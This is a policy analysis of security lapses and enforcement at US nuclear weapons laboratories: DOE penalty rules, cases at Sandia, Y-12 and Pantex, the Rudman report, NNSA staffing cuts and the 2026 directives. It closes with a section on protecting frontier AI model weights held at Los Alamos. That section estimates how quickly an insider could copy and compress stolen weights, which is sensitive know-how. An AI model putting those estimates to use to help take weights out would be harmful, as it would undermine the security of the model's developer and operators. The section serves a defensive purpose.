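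The Department of Energy's enforcement policy, an appendix to the regulation, describes the later steps. If investigators think a breach may warrant a fine, they normally meet the contractor in private to check the facts and discuss the causes and how to correct them. The contractor then receives a preliminary notice of violation, which describes the alleged breaches and usually proposes a penalty. NNSA issues these notices to its own contractors. The contractor can pay, admit the breach but ask for a lower penalty, or deny the breach. After considering the reply, officials either drop the matter or issue a final notice. A contractor that still objects can take its case to an administrative law judge or a federal court.

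Cases can also end earlier, because the current regulation lets the department settle at any time (eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules). For a less serious breach, the Office of Enforcement may send an enforcement letter, which lists what the contractor should improve but carries no fine. Lawrence Livermore's operating contractor received one on 6 August 2025 because people had brought unauthorised "controlled articles" into security areas (Department of Energy, *Enforcement Letter, Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC* (2025)). The term covers phones and other devices that can record or transmit.

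"Violation" has a broader meaning in these cases than in Order 470.7, where it implies that classified information was or may have been compromised. Under Part 824, a contractor commits a violation by breaking an enforceable security requirement, even if no unauthorized person saw classified information.

### How officials calculate the penalty

The regulation caps the fine for a single violation at $187,668, a figure that rises with inflation. Officials first decide how serious the violation was, and its severity level determines what share of the cap they start from:

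| Severity level | Type of violation | Share of the cap | Starting amount at the current cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Harmed national security or was highly likely to | 100% | $187,668 |
| II | Significant carelessness that could lead to harm | 50% | $93,834 |
| III | Less serious, but more than a minor concern | 10% | $18,767 |

They then adjust the amount. A contractor that finds a violation itself and reports it promptly can get up to 50 per cent off. Fixing the problem quickly and thoroughly can lower the penalty by up to another 50 per cent, but a slow or barely adequate fix can raise it by as much. A contractor that does well on both reporting and fixing the violation may pay nothing.

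The policy limits these discounts. A contractor normally gets no credit for reporting if the department had to prompt it. It also usually gets no credit when an event exposes a weakness it should have found earlier, such as when it belatedly discovers that a classified item on an inventory has disappeared. A shortage of money is not an excuse, but officials may waive the penalty if the contractor was following the department's written instructions.

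The rule's strongest provision counts each day of a continuing violation separately. A Level II violation that lasted a year could in theory bring fines of more than $34 million at the current cap. Under the policy, daily penalties are meant for companies that knew or should have known about a violation and did not report and correct it.

### Y-12 and Oak Ridge in 2016

On 1 February 2016 the Department of Energy issued a preliminary notice of violation to Babcock and Wilcox Technical Services Y-12 for the unauthorised handling and disposal of classified matter. Y-12 is a weapons plant, not a national laboratory. The department's online list, *Notices of Violation*, includes the notice but not the amount of the penalty. By that October another company, Consolidated Nuclear Security, was running the plant, so the notice could do little to change the new management's behaviour.

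The other action in 2016 did concern a national laboratory. On 28 September the department told UT-Battelle, the operating contractor of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, that it intended to investigate two unauthorised disclosures of classified information, according to the department's *Notice of Investigation Letters*. The case apparently did not lead to a fine by the usual route, because the department's list of violation notices up to November 2020 contains none against UT-Battelle for these disclosures. It may have ended with a settlement, a letter or a decision to take no action.

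After the Y-12 notice, the same list has 14 more entries up to November 2020, all about nuclear or worker safety. Security may have improved during those years, and the department may also have relied more on settlements and letters. The department settled with Honeywell, the contractor at NNSA's Kansas City plant, on 28 August 2025 after people without the proper clearance or need-to-know received classified information. The Department of Energy's *Settlement Agreement, Honeywell Federal Manufacturing and Technologies, LLC* (2025) announced the agreement without an amount. Counting notices of violation therefore understates how often the department acts.

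### Repeated cases at Sandia

The first of Sandia's recent fines came from a 2015 case. In 2012, a supervisor discovered that an employee's presentation contained classified information about nuclear weapon design. Investigators eventually found 47 versions on unsecured servers, some dating from 1997, and foreign citizens had been able to open them for years. When Sandia tried to remove the presentation, it searched only for files with the same title and missed copies under other names, according to Truthout's *Nuclear weapons labs hit with sizable fines for new security violations*. The operating contractor, Sandia Corporation, was fined $577,500 for six violations.

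Both Sandia and the department concluded that the information had been compromised. A compromise is more serious than a rule violation, but it does not prove that a foreign government obtained the files.

By 2019 a new company, National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, was running the laboratories, but the problem continued. In May 2021 the company settled another case about classified information on unapproved computer systems (Department of Energy, *Settlement Agreement, National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, LLC*, 2021).

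On 21 December 2022, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) brought a further case against Sandia, alleging three Level II violations: failing to assess its own security thoroughly, investigate incidents adequately, and protect classified information from unauthorised disclosure. NNSA's *Preliminary Notice of Violation*, a one-page fact sheet, put the proposed penalty at $205,000 after allowing for Sandia's corrective actions. It did not describe the information or identify who might have seen it. The severity level implies carelessness that could have led to harm, but does not establish that any harm occurred.

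The penalty averaged about $68,000 per violation, compared with $96,000 in 2015. The cap had risen with inflation since then, so the drop must reflect differences in severity or larger discounts. NNSA did not explain its calculation in the fact sheet.

Sandia also accounts for five of the ten entries in the Department of Energy's *Security enforcement documents*, an undated list of recent cases. One involved a Bluetooth device in a restricted area, and another involved objects that reveal secrets to anyone who sees them. Some of the five may be different stages of the same case. The list also does not show whether Sandia has more incidents than other sites or is more willing to report them.

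### Classified work on unapproved computers in Santa Barbara

In March 2024, Mission Support and Test Services discovered that people at the Special Technologies Laboratory in Santa Barbara, California, had processed classified information on computers not approved for it. The laboratory is part of the Nevada National Security Sites, which the contractor runs for NNSA, and is not one of the department's 17 national laboratories.

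The contractor recorded the incident as closed on 5 August 2024 but did not report the closure to the department's intelligence and counterintelligence office until February 2025. Enforcement staff visited the laboratory from 10 to 12 June, and on 10 September the Department of Energy (2025) wrote to the company's president to announce a formal investigation. Officials did not plan to return because they had the documents and interviews they needed from the June visit.

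The contractor took about five months to close the incident, and enforcement staff arrived ten months later. The department does not explain the wait in its letter. A slow investigation makes it harder to question people while their memories are fresh, though it does not necessarily mean that the computers remained in use.

In a separate safety case at the laboratory, an explosive test in June 2023 destroyed the vessel that was supposed to contain it. The Department of Energy (2025) wrote to the contractor about the results of its investigation on 31 July 2025, almost 26 months later, so long delays can also occur in safety cases.

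On 29 October 2026 the Russian news outlet AiF reported that staff at an American laboratory had processed secret information on unsuitable computers, creating a potential threat to national security. The headline and summary of the article, *В США выявили опасные нарушения при обработке секретных ядерных данных* (2026), do not name the laboratory. The description fits both Santa Barbara and the Sandia case that the department settled in 2021. On 2 November the department's list of security enforcement documents had no decision on Santa Barbara, though the list may have been out of date. Without an American document that identifies the laboratory, the article is not evidence that the Santa Barbara case has ended.

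### An unattended computer at Pantex

Pantex, like Y-12, is a weapons plant, not a national laboratory. In November 2025 its contractor, PanTeXas Deterrence, found a classified desktop computer unattended and improperly protected. The contractor reported in February 2026 that it had closed the incident. On 29 July the Department of Energy (2026) notified the contractor of a formal investigation, which would include interviews and a visit to the plant.

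The seriousness of this lapse depends on where the computer was, whether its drive was encrypted, and who could reach it while it was unattended, none of which the notice covers. As with the drives behind the photocopier at Los Alamos, someone may have been able to copy the data and leave the computer in place. The risk would be much lower in a room full of cleared staff than in a public corridor.

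### How long enforcement takes

Two older cases help put these delays in context: Sandia's presentation and a 2010 unauthorised disclosure at the Nevada National Security Site, a former nuclear test site that is not a national laboratory. NNSA first described the Nevada breach publicly in September 2014, when it proposed a fine, according to *NNSA Proposes $110,000 Fine for Security Incident at Nevada National Security Site* (Jacobson, 2014).

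| Site | Start | Enforcement step | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada National Security Site | Disclosure in 2010 | Proposed fine, September 2014 | 45 to 57 |
| Sandia | Discovery in 2012 | Proposed fine, May 2015 | 29 to 41 |
| Special Technologies Laboratory | Discovery in March 2024 | Formal investigation, September 2025 | About 18 |
| Pantex | Discovery in November 2025 | Formal investigation, July 2026 | 8 to 9 |

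The table omits the 2022 Sandia case because NNSA's fact sheet gives no discovery date. It does not show that enforcement has become faster, because the two recent cases had only reached the investigation stage. By early November 2026, at least 31 months after the discovery in Santa Barbara, the department had not listed an outcome.

Some delay is unavoidable because a contractor needs time to find every copy of a misplaced file and work out who could have seen it. But a penalty imposed years later may fall on managers who had nothing to do with the violation, or on a company that has already lost the contract.

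### The November 2025 warning to staff

On 22 November 2025, NNSA head Brandon Williams e-mailed employees, the laboratory directors and some heads of contractors about protecting information. He wrote that "past actions by NNSA-affiliated personnel" had undermined national leaders' confidence in the agency's ability to protect classified and sensitive information. He did not say what those actions were (Salem, 2025, *NNSA head Williams ‘saddened’ by compromise of classified info, according to memo*).

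Pantex discovered its unattended computer in the same month, but nothing in the e-mail connects the two. Williams could have meant a press leak, a series of incidents or something never made public. His wording suggests that officials above him had complained, but it does not establish that a foreign government had received any secrets.

He warned that people who broke the rules, deliberately or through gross negligence, could lose their clearances, face civil liability or go to prison. This approach differed from Part 824, which penalises companies and rewards them for reporting.

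### Fines compared with contract fees

A fine of $205,000 is better compared with the contractor's fee, which includes its profit, than with the whole contract, because most of the contract money pays for the work. The fine is tiny next to the contracts. NNSA spends more than $20 billion a year on nine operating contracts, according to GAO, or an average of about $2.2 billion each.

A fee of only 1 per cent on an average contract would give an operating contractor about $22 million, and Sandia's proposed fine was less than 1 per cent of that. After the stand-down at Los Alamos, NNSA withheld $5.8 million of the University of California's fee, 28 times the fine proposed for Sandia.

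The National Nuclear Security Administration (2025) adjusts the fee available to the company that runs the Santa Barbara laboratory to match the agency's budget, but the cap on fines rises only with inflation. As a result, a fine matters less to the contractor when budgets grow.

An enforcement case has costs beyond the fine. Under the letters about Santa Barbara and Pantex, both contractors had to keep separate accounts of what they spent on the investigations, because federal law restricts reimbursement. A published violation may also hurt a company when it bids for another contract. For a business that earns millions of dollars in fees, these costs probably matter more than a six-figure penalty. The fines alone are too small to deter much, and the prospect of losing part of the fee, or the whole contract, is a stronger reason to spend money on security.

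### The case for leniency

The department considers large fines less important than early identification and reporting of problems by contractors, which its policy describes as the "single most important goal" of the enforcement programme. Contractors see their own work every day, while inspectors visit occasionally and may learn of a problem only after something has gone wrong. Early reporting can keep a violation from becoming more serious and lets the department warn other sites with the same weakness. If every report brought a heavy fine, the companies that looked hardest for problems would pay the most.

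The case of Sandia's presentation supports this argument, because a supervisor, not an inspector, found the classified versions that had been on unsecured servers since 1997. A company that expects ruinous penalties has less reason to encourage such discoveries. Lower fines can also free money for repairs, although the policy doesn't require contractors to spend the savings that way. In the Nevada case, NNSA halved a possible $220,000 penalty because of the contractor's corrective action.

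But small fines also make the reward for reporting a violation small. Half of the starting amount for one Level II violation is about $47,000, which may be less than a company would spend on lawyers and staff time once an investigation began. The threat of daily penalties for a concealed violation is a much stronger incentive if the company thinks it might be caught.

Leniency also encourages reporting only if contractors notice their own mistakes, and their record of doing so is discouraging. Two of Sandia's three alleged violations in 2022 concerned poor self-assessments and poor inquiries into incidents. NNSA had cited Los Alamos for failures in the same two areas after the lab lost control of classified matter, according to the Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2015).

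The reduced fine for the contractor also does not protect the employee who must first report the mistake. A scientist who admits to typing classified information into the wrong computer may halve the contractor's fine and still lose a security clearance. Williams's e-mail could add to the fear of reporting that Baker and Hamilton described, if employees doubt that managers will distinguish an honest mistake from gross negligence.

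The department could encourage reporting by promising lighter treatment to employees who come forward quickly, while using its power to impose daily fines on companies that hide violations. It would still need enough inspectors to make concealment risky. Newhouse (2026), in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*, reported that staff losses had already reduced one part of NNSA's security oversight.

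## Why lapses recurred: contractors, oversight and reform

Small fines are only one possible reason the laboratories kept losing track of secrets. In June 1999 a panel led by Warren Rudman, a former Republican senator, gave a broader one, that the Energy Department's structure allowed its staff to outlast every reform. Congress responded within four months by passing a law to create the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Lapses continued under the new agency, and later remedies, such as new contractors and bigger fees, did not end them.

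### The Rudman report

President Clinton asked for the review on 18 March 1999, ten days after Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee. Rudman chaired the board of outside advisers that carried it out. The panel's other three members were a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, a Stanford physicist and a former head of Goldman Sachs. In 90 days the panel and its staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses, read more than 700 documents and visited Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia, Oak Ridge and Pantex, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999). They also drew on two decades of earlier warnings, including scores of critical reports by GAO, the Inspector General, outside commissions and the department's own security experts.

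Senior officials talked to the panel on condition that it not name them. This probably made them more candid, but readers cannot tell which complaints came from people with a grievance. The panel's task was to examine management, not to decide whether particular people had spied. It thought the damage to national security was unknown and might be unknowable.

In its *Findings* (1999), the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the department was a "dysfunctional bureaucracy" that could not reform itself. Responsibility for security was spread among so many offices that nobody had enough of it to make a difference. Until early 1999 Sandia answered to nine security organisations within the department. Its federal overseers included several programme offices in Washington and a local office of about 55 people, which reported to an Albuquerque office of about 1,300.

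Leaders also left before their reforms took hold. The department had nine secretaries in its first 22 years, and officials who disliked a change could wait for the secretary to leave. In December 1990 a task force appointed by Energy Secretary James Watkins condemned the department's management of security, but its proposals faded when a new administration arrived two years later. Deputy Secretary Charles Curtis drew up another list of measures in late 1996, and the department dropped them after he left. Security spending also fell by roughly a third over a decade.

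The panel's most detailed example was a presidential order to strengthen counterintelligence, which Clinton signed in February 1998. The Energy Secretary resigned that June, the day before the new counterintelligence chief delivered his study, and a new secretary was not sworn in until August. The laboratories did not receive a plan for carrying out the order until March 1999. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *Assessments*, some officials refused to help on the grounds that the changes wouldn't work. The panel took the delay as a sign that the department did not accept the president's authority, but the change of secretary explains some of it.

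The panel offered the National Reconnaissance Office, the Pentagon agency that runs spy satellites, as a model. Its roughly 250 contract officers managed more than 1,000 contracts. Its managers were responsible for security in their own programmes, and a contractor that fell short could lose its performance fee. The comparison shows that an agency can make responsibility for security clear, but it is weaker evidence that the same arrangement would work at a weapons laboratory, where scientists need regular contact with colleagues doing open research. The panel also called the contrast between the department and agencies such as NASA "a controlled experiment of a sort". That overstated the case, because those agencies did different work and held different secrets.

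The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *Reorganization* proposed moving nuclear weapons work into a new agency with its own budget, lawyers, inspector general and personnel system. The agency could be semi-autonomous, staying inside the department under a director who answered only to the Energy Secretary, or independent, reporting to the president as NASA does. The panel debated the two options at length without choosing one. It agreed that the laboratories should never belong to the Defense Department, and warned that reorganisation would probably not be enough unless employees' attitudes to security also changed.

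### A new agency inside the old department

Congress chose to make the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) a semi-autonomous agency within the department. Clinton signed the law creating it on 5 October 1999, and it opened on 1 March 2000. Its employees and contractors were to take direction from the Energy Secretary and the NNSA administrator, but not from other department officials.

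Clinton disliked this separation. When he signed the law, he told Energy Secretary Bill Richardson to perform the administrator's duties himself and to let department officials hold posts in both organisations. Many in Congress saw this as a way around the law, and Congress later banned such double appointments. The first administrator, General John Gordon, took office in the summer of 2000. By then the two hard drives had disappeared from Los Alamos. Baker and Hamilton soon found that nobody knew who was in charge of the emergency team's security.

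The agency was only weeks old when the drives were lost, so the loss was not a fair test of it. The more lasting problem was that the law let two groups of officials claim authority over security. NNSA had its own security chief, while the department kept a security office that wrote rules for all its sites. That office could set policy but could not order NNSA's staff to carry it out, so each side could blame the other when something went wrong.

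In 2014 an advisory panel created by Congress and led by the former Lockheed Martin chief executive Norman Augustine and the retired admiral Richard Mies concluded that the experiment with semi-autonomy had failed. It wanted to bring the nuclear weapons programme back under a stronger Energy Secretary, almost the reverse of Rudman's advice. Congress did not abolish NNSA, and the Department of Energy's August 2026 security order still reflects the compromise of 1999. The order applies to NNSA, but the administrator can set separate policies unless the Secretary disapproves. If the order conflicts with NNSA's founding law, the law prevails.

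A fully independent agency might not have done better than NNSA. Independence would have ended the overlap between two security offices, but the agency would have lost a cabinet secretary who could argue for its budget. It would also have inherited the same contractors, buildings and staff.

### New contractors and bigger fees

Rudman's panel cited a 1998 government assessment that the department had no adequate way to reward or punish contractors for their everyday security, short of ending a contract. In April 2003, after a scandal over purchasing and missing property at Los Alamos, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham announced that other organisations could compete to run the laboratory. The University of California had held the contract without competition for 60 years.

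Los Alamos National Security, the company that won, took over in June 2006. Police found the archivist's classified papers that October, but the department put most of the blame on the university's management. The missing computers are a better test of whether changing the contractor improved security, because the new company had been in charge for more than two and a half years when NNSA criticised the laboratory over them in early 2009. Mishandling of classified information also continued at Sandia after a new contractor arrived.

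A new contractor mainly replaces the top managers and keeps the same networks and vaults and most of the employees. The University of California was also a partner in both companies that later ran Los Alamos, so the department never fully replaced it there. Competition may still have helped by making the threat of losing a contract credible, but there is no consistent count of incidents to show whether security improved.

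The new contract also put much more money at risk. The university could earn $8.7 million in performance fees in the year of the 2004 stand-down, and its successor could earn several times as much. In 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in southern New Mexico and contaminated it with radioactive material. NNSA withheld about nine-tenths of the successor's fee for that year and later decided not to extend its contract.

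That was a safety failure that nobody could have hidden, but most security lapses become known only because the contractor looks for them and reports them. A large fee gives a company more reason to prevent lapses, but also more reason to avoid finding them. Fees can improve security only if the department has its own way of finding out what is happening at a site.

### The Y-12 intrusion

In the years before 2012, NNSA moved in the opposite direction, toward a system called contractor assurance. The company running a site assesses its own work and reports the results, while federal staff concentrate on whether the company's system is sound. This has advantages, since contractors know their sites better than visiting inspectors do and officials avoid duplicating one another's checks. Two years before the intrusion, the department had also begun to cut back its safety and security directives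 because managers complained that they were burdensome.

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12. They painted slogans on the wall of the building where the plant stores highly enriched uranium, splashed it with human blood and struck it with a hammer. Guards inside heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. The fence alarms had gone off, but guards were used to false alarms, and a camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. The first guard to arrive did not treat the activists as a serious threat.

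In a report that August, the department's Inspector General described poor responses to alarms, a backlog of repairs to security equipment and too much reliance on stopgaps such as extra patrols. One company ran the plant and maintained the cameras while another employed the guards, so the guards could not order repairs to the cameras they depended on. Neither the contractors' own assessments nor federal oversight had led anyone to correct these weaknesses.

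Federal officials at the site told the Inspector General's staff that they had instructions to judge whether the contractor achieved its goals, not how it did the work. Under this approach, known as "eyes on, hands off", an official could see guards filling in for broken equipment and still believe that intervening was not part of the job.

A few weeks later a federal inspector found a copy of a security test, with answers, in a guard's patrol car. Inspectors were about to use the test to check whether guards knew their duties. The Inspector General found that the department had asked staff of the contractor under inspection to check the questions for accuracy, and that managers had then circulated the test.

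The activists did not enter the building, and nobody stole uranium or secrets. Self-assessment removed an outside check that might have got the broken camera repaired. Federal inspection is not a sure remedy, since inspectors had given Los Alamos their top rating a few months before the hard drives vanished. Both failures suggest that checking plans and procedures is a poor substitute for realistic, unannounced tests, such as sending someone to climb the fence or remove a disk.

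### Culture, authority, penalties and burdensome rules

Many of Rudman's witnesses blamed the culture of the weapons laboratories. Scientists make progress by sharing results, and they may resent rules written by administrators who do not understand their work. The panel called this attitude arrogance, though it admitted that nobody agreed on how to define the culture. Some of the record fits this account, including the official resistance to Clinton's order. But the guards at Y-12 were not scientists, and a tradition of open research does not explain why a camera stayed broken for months. Nor does it explain the 2004 search for two disks that had never existed, which resulted from a mistake with bar code labels.

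Confused authority explains more of the cases. It was unclear who was in charge of the emergency team's shared vault, responsibility for guards and cameras at Y-12 was split, and NNSA's authority was long disputed. The best evidence is that Los Alamos controlled its disks better after 2004, once full-time custodians had sole charge of them, although this did not stop the archivist from using her own thumb drive.

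Weak penalties may explain why companies spent too little on security, but they do not explain the behaviour of individual employees, since employees could lose their jobs, clearances or savings. Los Alamos dismissed people after several of these incidents, and Baker and Hamilton argued that fear of punishment made staff slower to report a loss.

The opposite complaint is that the department had too many rules of the wrong kind. The Commission on Science and Security made this case most fully in 2002. Richardson had set up the commission in 2000 under John Hamre, a former deputy defense secretary, when many scientists were angry about polygraphs and restrictions on foreign colleagues. It concluded that the department's policies risked harming both its science and its security.

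Its argument began with a divide between scientists and security staff. People who do not know how research works may write rules that obstruct it without protecting much. The department's label "sensitive unclassified information", for example, had no clear definition, so scientists had to guess what they could discuss. Employees who meet many pointless rules stop respecting the useful ones, and comply only on paper or find ways around them. Good scientists may also leave, or never apply. A laboratory that loses them does worse research and has fewer people who can tell which secrets still matter.

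The commission wanted laboratory directors to be responsible for both science and security, so that one person had to weigh them against each other. It also wanted the department to concentrate on its most valuable secrets instead of protecting everything equally. Its argument gained some support in 2004, when two Los Alamos employees signed an inventory they had not carried out, as people tend to do when they consider a check a formality.

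But heavy rules cannot explain every lapse. The department had dropped its inventories of Secret documents eight years before the hard drives went missing, and almost no rules required staff to record who removed something from a vault. Wen Ho Lee was able to reclassify his files by typing a short command. The department had plenty of rules, but few covered the most dangerous step in these cases. Hamre's remedy of fewer rules, aimed at the most important secrets, would have suited these cases better than his account of overburdened scientists explains them.

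Confused authority best explains why reforms faded, and badly designed rules best explain why staff took shortcuts. Some lapses would have happened anyway. The weapons laboratories and plants employ tens of thousands of people and hold millions of classified items, so even a very low error rate would produce incidents every year. Recurring incidents alone therefore do not prove that a reform failed. Stronger evidence of failure is that inspectors kept finding the same weaknesses after managers had promised to fix them.

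### Fewer federal overseers

NNSA lost 236 of its federal employees, or 11.9 per cent, between early fiscal year 2025 and the second quarter of fiscal year 2026. GAO attributed the fall to very limited hiring and to employees choosing to retire or resign. The agency had promised in 2024 to rebuild its workforce, but presidential directives in early 2025 led it to stop planning to do so.

The government-wide hiring freeze that began in January 2025 exempted national security posts. NNSA still hired only 35 people over four quarters while 256 left, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), a blog article that summarises GAO's full report. Of those who left, 112 had accepted a government offer of paid leave before resignation or retirement. Staff numbers in occupations NNSA considers critical to its mission fell by 13.6 per cent,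 faster than in the workforce as a whole.

Officials told GAO that they had scaled back some oversight, including oversight of nuclear materials security. At one field office, which GAO did not name, the security staff responsible for this work shrank by about 40 per cent. The Los Alamos field office lost about 18 per cent of its employees and the Y-12 office about 15 per cent. NNSA hopes that technology, including AI, will make the remaining staff more efficient, but officials acknowledged that employees' limited expertise and the restrictions on using AI with classified information are obstacles.

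These figures do not show that anyone lost a secret as a result. GAO specifically mentioned materials in its finding about reduced oversight, and protecting plutonium and uranium is a different task from protecting documents. A smaller federal staff is not always worse. Rudman's panel thought the department had far too many overseers, and NNSA's entire federal workforce of 1,755 is now only about a third larger than the Albuquerque office was in 1999.

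The panel, however, wanted fewer layers of officials with clearer duties. The recent cuts depended on who chose to leave, so they could remove an experienced security specialist as easily as a redundant manager. NNSA was already short of staff before the cuts. An NNSA study cited by GAO in 2024 put the agency's ideal federal workforce at the equivalent of 2,369 full-time employees by fiscal year 2026. The gap of about 600 between that figure and the headcount is large, although the two are not directly comparable.

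### The August 2026 directives

The Department of Energy announced its revised laboratory directives on 13 August 2026. In the department's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that removing unnecessary barriers would leave scientists, engineers and technicians freer to concentrate on their missions. The department also cited more than three decades of recommendations from Congress, GAO, the National Academies and others who had found its directives needlessly complex. Berkeley Lab told its staff that modernisation did not mean a weaker commitment to standards.

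The main security change was Order 470.7, which replaced eight earlier orders on subjects such as guards, classified documents and nuclear materials. The department said it wanted to replace uniform, detailed instructions with protection that matches the risk at each site. It expected this to control costs, reduce delays and let sites adapt to new threats. The order emphasizes plutonium, enriched uranium and other nuclear materials whose loss would have severe consequences.

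Contractors now work out many of the details locally, writing their own programmes for locks and keys, vault construction, secure storage, searches at entrances and exits, and the control of phones and other devices. Federal officials must approve the resulting plan, and only they can accept the remaining risk. Contractors must regularly assess their own performance and report the results.

Some requirements remain outside the local plans. Federal regulations still govern classified information. A companion order, the Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026), replaced the 2011 rules on weapon data. NNSA's sites must still plan against a standard description of the attackers they might face, while the department's other sites can write their own description.

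*Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, an earlier statement for the Union of Concerned Scientists (Lyman, 2026), criticised the department for replacing hundreds of pages of requirements for experimental reactors with vague standards that would be hard to enforce. Order 470.7 partly answers that concern for the laboratories, because an approved site plan has the same legal force as a department order and officials can fine a contractor that breaks it. But officials can enforce only what the plan contains, so if a contractor writes a vague commitment and the federal reviewer accepts it, they may have nothing definite to enforce.

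The order partly follows Hamre's advice by letting sites spend more effort on what matters most. But it also has contractors assess themselves again, which was part of the arrangement that failed at Y-12. The main safeguard is a federal official who knows the site well enough to reject a weak plan and has time to check whether the contractor follows an approved one. At Lawrence Livermore in 2011, auditors found incomplete computer security plans and changes that the responsible federal official had not approved. The new order gives these officials more to judge at a time when NNSA has fewer people to do the work.

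## What the record means for holding frontier AI models

In May 2025, OpenAI representatives arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases holding the weights of o3, then one of the company's most advanced models, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Staff installed the model on the Venado supercomputer. How much the laboratory's earlier lapses matter for such a model depends mainly on who can copy the weights and how well the owner protects its own copies.

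### Where the models run

The briefcases followed an agreement announced in January 2025. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado for researchers at all three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory said it would move Venado to a classified network. By 28 August it had done so, and o3 was running there for work on subjects such as the ageing of plutonium (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Scientists type questions at their desktop computers, much as the public does with ChatGPT, but the network has no connection to the internet. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on the model.

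Venado is the clearest public example of a laboratory holding a company's secret weights, but o3 is no longer a frontier model. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI was selling government agencies access to GPT-5.6 by August 2026. Los Alamos may have installed something newer since 2025. If it has not, someone who stole the weights from Venado would get a model that OpenAI has already surpassed.

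The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) describes two more supercomputers coming to Los Alamos, Mission and Vision. According to Vox, one is for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science, partly because moving Venado to the classified network had cut off other projects that used it.

Both machines are part of the Genesis Mission, a much larger programme that President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. It began in the Energy Department, but more than 15 agencies now take part. The White House announced its funding in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Its consortium includes all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 outside organisations, according to the Department of Energy. Horwath (2026) reported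 in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* that the two laboratories lead 13 projects, on subjects such as fusion and nuclear fuel. NNSA's part is classified AI development, according to ExecutiveGov.

Much of this work involves no secret weights. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is recruiting partners for a collection of open-weight models, which anyone may download. Nobody needs to steal a published model, and its developer can no longer control it, as Khawam (2026) pointed out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A laboratory that uses one still has to prevent tampering and protect anything sensitive the model learns from further training.

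Secret weights on an open research system would be more exposed than those on Venado. The break-ins at Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest were on unclassified networks, which have to let outsiders in. Oak Ridge leases and operates a supercomputer called Lux, and supplies it with power and data, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model*. The laboratory also leads the American Science Cloud, a platform that links the laboratories' computers, data and AI models. GovCIO Media & Research's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* reported that the first round of funding gave 342 organisations access.

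When a laboratory uses a model through a company's cloud, as agencies do with GPT-5.6, the weights stay on the company's servers, so a lapse at the laboratory cannot expose them. The danger is that a scientist will type a secret into a service not approved for it, as Los Alamos employees did with e-mail in 2004.

The department is also considering private AI data centres on its land and identified 16 possible sites in 2025. A company that leased a site and ran its own building would hold its own model weights, so the laboratory's history of mishandling files would matter little. Physical security would matter more, because a lease could split responsibility for guards and cameras between two companies, as happened at Y-12 before the 2012 intrusion.

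### Weights compared with weapon files

The files that Wen Ho Lee copied to tape are a useful comparison because investigators described them in such detail.

| | Lee's weapon files | Weights of a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 800 megabytes | About 2 terabytes for a trillion parameters |
| Portability | Ten tapes | One pocket-sized drive |
| Who needs the file itself | Designers who read and change it | A few administrators |
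| Availability | Can stay locked away between uses | Must stay loaded while anyone uses the model |
| What a thief needs besides the file | Nuclear material, factories and expert designers | Suitable chips and software |

A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) would occupy 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The trillion figure is only an illustration, because AI companies rarely publish the size of their models. Copying 2 terabytes would take about 4.4 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, or 27 minutes over one ten times faster. A thief could also store each parameter less precisely, in half a byte. This would shrink the file to 500 gigabytes and the slower transfer to just over an hour, but would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

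The full file is 2,500 times the size of Lee's collection and would have filled more than 13,000 of his tapes. The research organisation RAND argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that this size makes theft easier to notice or prevent. That is true of an intruder sending data out over the internet, but less so of an insider at a supercomputing centre, where simulations routinely produce files of several terabytes and a drive of that capacity fits in a pocket.

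Weights are easier to protect than weapon files in one respect, because people can use a model without being able to read its weights. A weapon designer has to open an input deck to work with it, so anyone who can use the file can usually copy it. A scientist who questions o3 needs only the answers, so a laboratory could let thousands of people use the model through an interface that passes only text. RAND recommended such interfaces, though its experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights themselves. Some thought no more than a few dozen should, and others considered so small a number unnecessary or unworkable.

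Keeping the model loaded makes it harder to secure. Staff can lock a disk of weapon data in a safe overnight, but a model that serves three laboratories has to stay in the memory of many chips for as long as anyone is using it, and the people who maintain those chips need access at all hours.

A complete copy of an AI model is also easier to exploit than stolen weapons files. Training GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, reportedly cost $78 million, but RAND estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent for every 750 words or so. A thief could use the copy without the company's restrictions or monitoring. Lee's files, by contrast, might have saved a foreign weapons programme years of work but would not have been enough to build a weapon.

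Stolen model weights, however, lose their value faster than stolen weapon designs. The dimensions of a working warhead can help a foreign designer for decades, while o3 went from frontier model to obsolete in little more than a year. The harm from a theft therefore depends on how dangerous the model is and how soon other countries would have built something similar.

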